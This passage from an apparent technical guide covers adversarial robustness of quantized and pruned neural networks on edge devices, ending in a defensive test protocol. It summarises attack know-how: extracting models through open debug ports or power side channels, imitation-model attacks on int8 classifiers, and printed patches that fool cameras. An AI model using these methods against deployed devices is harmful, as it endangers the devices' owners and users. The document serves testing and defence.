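Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested whether compression could provide some robustness without adversarial training. They used two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, trained in the ordinary way to identify imagined movements from EEG recordings of brain activity. The attack budget was 0.005 on standardised signals, so it is not comparable with the image budgets.

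| EEGNet version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| Int8, quantized after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| Int8, quantization-aware training | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| 70% of the weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |

None of the versions gained meaningful robustness. The 70% pruned network's accuracy fell by only two points under attack, but its clean accuracy was already close to chance for four classes.

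Rehman and Shafique also measured how well attacks transferred between versions:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{direct}}}.$$

Each A is the target network's accuracy on clean inputs, on adversarial examples made with another version of the network, or on examples made for the target itself. An efficiency of 1 means transferred examples lower accuracy as much as direct ones. The efficiency was 0.994 from floating-point EEGNet to its int8 version and 0.963 to the half-pruned version, so pruning made transfer only slightly less effective.

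The input gradients of the floating-point and int8 networks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 for EEGNet. By contrast, Costa and Pinto report a cosine similarity of zero for CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, even between floating point and int16. This result is hard to reconcile with their finding that almost all AutoAttack examples transferred. The way they converted integer networks back to floating point may have affected the measurement.

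### Speed and power after quantization

Whether int8 saves time depends on the hardware and software. Rehman and Shafique ran their ordinarily trained networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a GPU, using NVIDIA's TensorRT software. Int8 reduced ShallowConvNet's latency by 26% and its power draw by 21%, which implies about 42% less energy per inference. EEGNet took 2.09 times as long and drew 2% more power, so each inference used a little over twice as much energy. TensorRT ran one of EEGNet's layers in floating point and spent extra time converting between formats.

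The change of software had little effect on the attacks. The deployed version of EEGNet agreed with the simulated int8 network on 97.4% of clean inputs and 97.8% of attacked ones. For ShallowConvNet, agreement was about 95% on both. Simulation is therefore useful for finding problems early, but the disagreements are a reason to test the deployed network too.

### An order of operations

1. **Choose an architecture that fits in int8.** Check the storage for weights and the peak memory for activations, and run an untrained int8 version on the device to measure latency. This can reveal a problem like EEGNet's before any time goes into robust training.

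2. **Train robustly in floating point.** Use averaged PGD or a fast method, and confirm with AutoAttack that the network is robust at the intended budget. Quantization cannot repair a network that has collapsed.

3. **Prune next, if necessary.** Continue adversarial training on the remaining weights, then repeat the robustness test. Retraining on clean images alone risks removing the robustness.

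4. **Quantize to int8 after training.** Use representative images to set the activation ranges. Including some attacked images is a cheap precaution against clipping unusual activations, though none of these studies tested whether it helps.

5. **Compare the int8 network with the floating-point one on the same images.** In the studies with PGD-trained networks, int8 changed clean accuracy by less than half a point. A much larger drop suggests a poorly chosen scale or outlier weights. A sudden rise in robust accuracy may mean that the attack is struggling with the rounding.

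6. **Train further only if the loss is too large.** Start from the robust weights, and use either adversarial examples or distillation from the robust floating-point network. If the device has enough memory and time, int16 is another option that avoids further training.

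## Testing whether the defence holds on the device

An int8 network can match its floating-point original on every attacked image and still be easy to fool. Both versions may share a flaw that the attack was too weak to find, or the test may give the attacker less access than a real one would have.

### What an attacker can know and do

A device's owner can often read the model on it. A phone app carries its model inside the installation package, which anyone can download and unpack. A common weak point on microcontrollers is a debugging port that the manufacturer left open. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry et al.) describes how researchers extracted the memory of products from Amazon, Google, Samsung and others. Microcontrollers usually have a setting that blocks such access, but the developer has to switch it on. Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions can also reveal a network's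 layers and weights. Hiding intermediate values behind random numbers defends against this, but can take more than seven times as many processor cycles.

Manufacturers tend to ship the same model to every customer, so an attacker who reads the model on one device can usually attack all the others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, generated adversarial examples on one device's model and tried them on other devices. Adversarial training blocked 0% of them, and the companion paper by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Mind Your Boundaries*, reports the same figure.

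That 0% is less bad than it sounds, because the papers probably count only examples that had already fooled the first copy. Identical networks give identical answers, so those examples must fool every other copy too, whatever the training method. A network with 50% robust accuracy would still resist the attack on half of the images, on every device, but an attacker could reuse any successful example across all the devices.

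Making the copies different stops some adversarial examples from carrying over between them. In the first paper, retraining the model with different settings blocked 44% of the carried-over examples at the smallest attack budget and 30% at the largest. Altering each copy's structure and weights before shipping blocked 57% and 35%. The companion paper's method, which adds noise to the direction of each weight vector but keeps its length, blocked 69% on average and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Both methods protect much less if the attacker obtains the manufacturer's original model. In the first paper, examples made on the original fooled the altered copies 80% of the time. Altering the weights might also undo some of the robustness, since Dangarikar and Merkel found adversarially trained networks more sensitive to faulty weights than ordinary ones.

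Fast training makes retraining more practical. At the benchmark's speed, training ten CIFAR-10 networks with LIET would take about seven hours, and a manufacturer could then distribute them at random across devices. This would limit the damage from an attack but not prevent it, because adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks.

An attacker who cannot read the weights can still feed in images and see the model's outputs. But for a mass-produced device, it is safer to assume that someone will extract the model, so the main test should give the attack full access to the weights.

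### Gradient masking

Full access helps an attack only if the gradients are informative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients.

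They list five signs of masking, each of which should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one with the same budget.
- Attacks without access to gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
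- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A network can pass one of these checks and still mask its gradients, so a developer should run several. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, a 2020 study, found that networks with one-bit weights and activations behaved normally as the attack budget grew but failed two other checks.

High confidence alone can cause masking. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss as

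$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where the $z_i$ are the scores, the $p_i$ are the probabilities and y is the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 12 points. Multiplying both scores by ten changes none of the network's answers, but it raises the lead to 120. The other class then has a probability of about $10^{-52}$, which a 32-bit floating-point number rounds to zero. Both terms vanish, and PGD has no direction to move in. AutoAttack's scale-independent loss avoids this problem.

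### Two sources of masking in this defence

Single-step training can itself produce misleading gradients. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that a network trained on single-step attacks had learned to make its own gradient less informative. The network resisted single-step attacks computed on itself but made more errors on attacks computed on other networks.

PGD exposes most collapses of this kind, but it can still overstate robustness in networks that have not collapsed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 for a wide ResNet trained with its adaptive-norm method, but 42.43% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so this gap of nearly nine points does not prove masking, but the gap for averaged PGD training in the FastAT Benchmark was only 3.7 points.

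Integer arithmetic is the other source of masking. A rounded activation is a step function, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, explain that when an attack estimates gradients by slightly changing the input, the estimate is zero if the activation stays on the same step and far too large if it crosses to the next.

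Bernhard and colleagues tested ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with weights and activations of one to four bits. At four bits, the ZOO attack, which estimates gradients by nudging the input, left accuracy at 73%. The C&W attack, which ignored the rounding when it computed gradients, left 5%. When they rounded the weights but not the activations, ZOO reduced accuracy to 0%, so the apparent robustness came from rounding the activations. Gradients estimated by nudging the input were mostly zero on Costa and Pinto's int8 network too, even though int8 has much finer steps.

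Masking can also make an adversarially trained network look more robust than it is. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD and 2-bit activations. One version that applied tanh before rounding had 71.0% accuracy when the attack could use its gradients but 61.6% under attacks that couldn't, which is the second sign in the list above. A version with a ReLU-type function had 48.9% and 59.4% respectively, the normal order, so the masking came mainly from the tanh function.

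In the worst case, single-step training has collapsed and the developer tests only the int8 file, where rounding can block the attacks that would have revealed the collapse. The developer therefore needs to test the floating-point network as well, even though it will never run on the device.

### Attacking through an imitation model

An attacker can avoid the rounded gradients by training a floating-point imitation of the device's model. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tested this on the standard int8 ResNet for CIFAR-10 from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark. They assumed an attacker who knows that the model uses int8, has suitable images and sees only the model's final answers. Their imitation models agreed with the target on about 83% of images.

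Adversarial examples prepared on the imitation with PGD at ε = 8/255 cut the int8 network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a loss of 47.3 percentage points. Huckelberry and colleagues compare this with 19.7 points for the best earlier attack that reads the model's scores. They took that figure from Costa and Pinto, whose results also include stronger attacks:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | What the attacker sees | Points lost, int8 | Points lost, floating point |
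|---|---|---|---|
| PGD through an imitation model | answers | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Square Attack, limited straight-line distance | scores | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Square Attack, limited change per value | scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| GeoDA | answers | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Boundary Attack | answers | 81.0 | 80.6 |

The Boundary Attack and GeoDA did more damage than the imitation model, but they need thousands of queries for every image. The imitation model needs 50,000 queries once and none for later images. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that those 50,000 queries take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller, so brief access to one device could be enough. The table is not a fair ranking, because the attacks were allowed to change the images by different amounts. The version of Square Attack that limits the change per value could move each value by only about 0.01, a third of the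 limit for the imitation attack.

The result counts strongly against the idea that int8 models are naturally more robust. Int8 seemed much more robust under Square Attack, but the advantage disappeared once the attack no longer depended on the int8 network's responses to small changes. The result does not show that int8 is more vulnerable either, because the imitation attack lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in floating point, and a difference of 2.7 points on 1,000 images could easily be chance. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that transferred attacks often work better against heavily quantized networks than against full-precision ones, but these figures give little support for that at eight bits.

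Bernhard and colleagues, by contrast, found that most attacks transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks. But their quantized networks used at most four bits, and they trained each network separately, whereas an attacker would train an imitation on the target's own outputs. Their result is therefore weak evidence that an int8 network is safe.

Huckelberry and colleagues mention no defence on either of their targets, so the drop to 38.0% is not direct evidence about an adversarially trained network. Their second target, a person detector, lost at most 12.7 points. They suggest that a network with only two classes has a simpler boundary that is harder to cross. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA had no effect on Costa and Pinto's version of this detector, even in floating point. But transferred AutoAttack examples fooled the int8 version almost every time, so the failure of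 the other two attacks did not show that the detector was robust.

### A test protocol

The tests below go from the floating-point network to the finished device. The numbers assume ten equally common classes and a network trained on perturbations of up to 8/255. Every test uses the same set of at least 1,000 test images. With 1,000 images, chance can move a robust accuracy near 45% by about three percentage points in either direction.

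1. **Attack an undefended network.** Train the same architecture in the ordinary way and run AutoAttack on it at 8/255. Its accuracy should fall almost to zero. If it keeps more than a few per cent, the test has failed, because the attack or its set-up is not working.

2. **Run AutoAttack on the robust floating-point network.** Accuracy near zero means that training collapsed. Accuracy more than about ten points below the PGD-50 result is also a failure until someone has explained the gap. One of AutoAttack's losses uses the four highest scores, so it cannot work on a person detector with two classes. There, use PGD to maximise the wrong class's score minus the correct one's.

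3. **Raise the budget.** Repeat the attack at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 levels. Accuracy should fall steadily. At 128 levels, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the network can then be right about only one class in ten. Accuracy clearly above 10% at that budget is a failure of the attack, and it casts doubt on the results at smaller budgets too.

4. **Transfer the attacks to the int8 network.** Use PGD examples that spend the whole budget as well as AutoAttack's, and round them to whole pixel levels, as a camera would. Then attack a simulated int8 network directly, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. Athalye and colleagues recommend this approach for operations without useful gradients. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. The int8 network fails if its robust accuracy is more than about three points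 below the floating-point network's. If it is much higher, treat the attack as too weak and do not report an improvement.

5. **Attack the int8 network with queries.** Run Square Attack and one attack that sees only the final answers. Most of this belongs in a simulator, since Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that Square Attack would need at least nine hours on their fastest microcontroller. If these attacks fool many images that survived the transferred ones, the previous step failed and the lower accuracy is the one to report. If they fool few images, that proves little, because rounding can block them.

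6. **Repeat with several seeds.** New seeds for the attack can only lower the result, because an image must survive all of them. New seeds for training test something else, namely whether the recipe is reliable. One collapse is enough to fail a recipe that will retrain models automatically without a full test. Five runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Whatever the average, the network that goes into the product must pass the earlier tests itself.

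7. **Test the final binary on the real hardware.** Feed the stored clean and attacked images directly into the device and compare its answers with the simulator's. At the speed of Huckelberry and colleagues' slowest board, 2,000 images take about eight minutes. The device fails if its robust accuracy is more than three points below the simulator's, or if the two disagree much more often on attacked images than on clean ones. Rehman and Shafique's deployed networks showed no such difference. Check on the same device that readout protection is on.

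Testing at several budgets also helps a developer choose between networks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that robustness is a curve and that a single budget can give a misleading ranking, because one network's accuracy may fall faster than another's as the budget grows. When they varied the budget for ten ImageNet models, every model moved by at least two places in the AutoAttack ranking.

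They build the curve from attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. Suppose a network gets one of five images wrong from the start, and the smallest changes that fool it on the other four are 3, 7, 9 and 20 levels. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 2 levels, 60% at 4, 40% at 8 and 20% at 16. One search per image gives all of these figures. The true curve may be lower, since a better attack might find smaller changes.

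### Changes outside the trained budget

Training with a cap of eight levels per value gives little assurance against changes that exceed the cap. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on capped changes gives limited robustness when the attacker faces a different kind of limit. For example, an attacker might have to stay within a straight-line distance of 0.5 from the original image. A change of that size spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about two levels, well within the cap. If the change is concentrated on 100 values, it alters each by nearly 13 levels, which is more than any change used in training.

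Some robustness carries over, since Costa and Pinto's PGD-trained network also withstood larger changes, measured by straight-line distance, than the undefended one. However, Scionis and colleagues warn that networks robust to changes spread across the image may be much weaker against changes to only a few values, and current benchmarks do not cover these concentrated changes.

A patch is an extreme case of a concentrated change. A 6-by-6 patch covers only 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image but can set those pixels to any value. The patch can move the image a straight-line distance of up to 10.4, whereas changing every value in the image by eight levels moves it 1.7. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) created patches on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to 8-bit versions. One type of patch succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on the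 8-bit versions, compared with 86% to 89% at full precision. Rounding erases very small changes but hardly affects a high-contrast patch.

Guesmi and colleagues also compared three defences on an 8-bit ResNet. Under the first, designed for small pixel changes, patch attacks succeeded 82.4% of the time. Training on patches lowered this to 46.7%, but the rate rose to 73.7% for patches unlike those in training. Their own method, which trains on patches while switching between bit widths, lowered the two rates to 24.2% and 26.7% respectively. These figures need independent confirmation, because the same study reports 74.5% accuracy under PGD-20 for a PGD-trained network, which is less than four points below its clean accuracy and far above what similar networks usually reach.

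Adversarial patches matter for edge devices because an attacker can print them. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a sticker that hides a car from a parking detector and a clothing pattern that defeats a security camera, although they did not test either. An attacker using such an object needs no access to the camera's data, and the same object can work on every device with the same model.

**Noise and blur.** A network that resists every change within the cap on a given image also resists random noise within the cap, but sensor noise can exceed it. If the noise has a standard deviation of eight levels, about a third of the values in an image move by more than eight. Blur also exceeds the cap at sharp edges. For example, averaging neighbouring pixels of 50 and 200 moves each by 75 levels. None of the int8 studies discussed here measured accuracy under noise or blur, so developers must measure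 it themselves.

Training on several kinds of attack at once can protect a model against more of them, but *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) points out that this assumes the defender knows the attacks in advance. The paper treats robustness to unforeseen attacks as a separate problem.

The simplest test is to compare the robust int8 network with an ordinary int8 network of the same architecture under each change to the input that the device is likely to encounter in use. The developer applies the same noise and blur to both networks but optimises the patches separately for each. If the robust network is no more accurate under a given change, adversarial training has not helped against it, and the developer needs to add that change to the training data or protect the device in another way.
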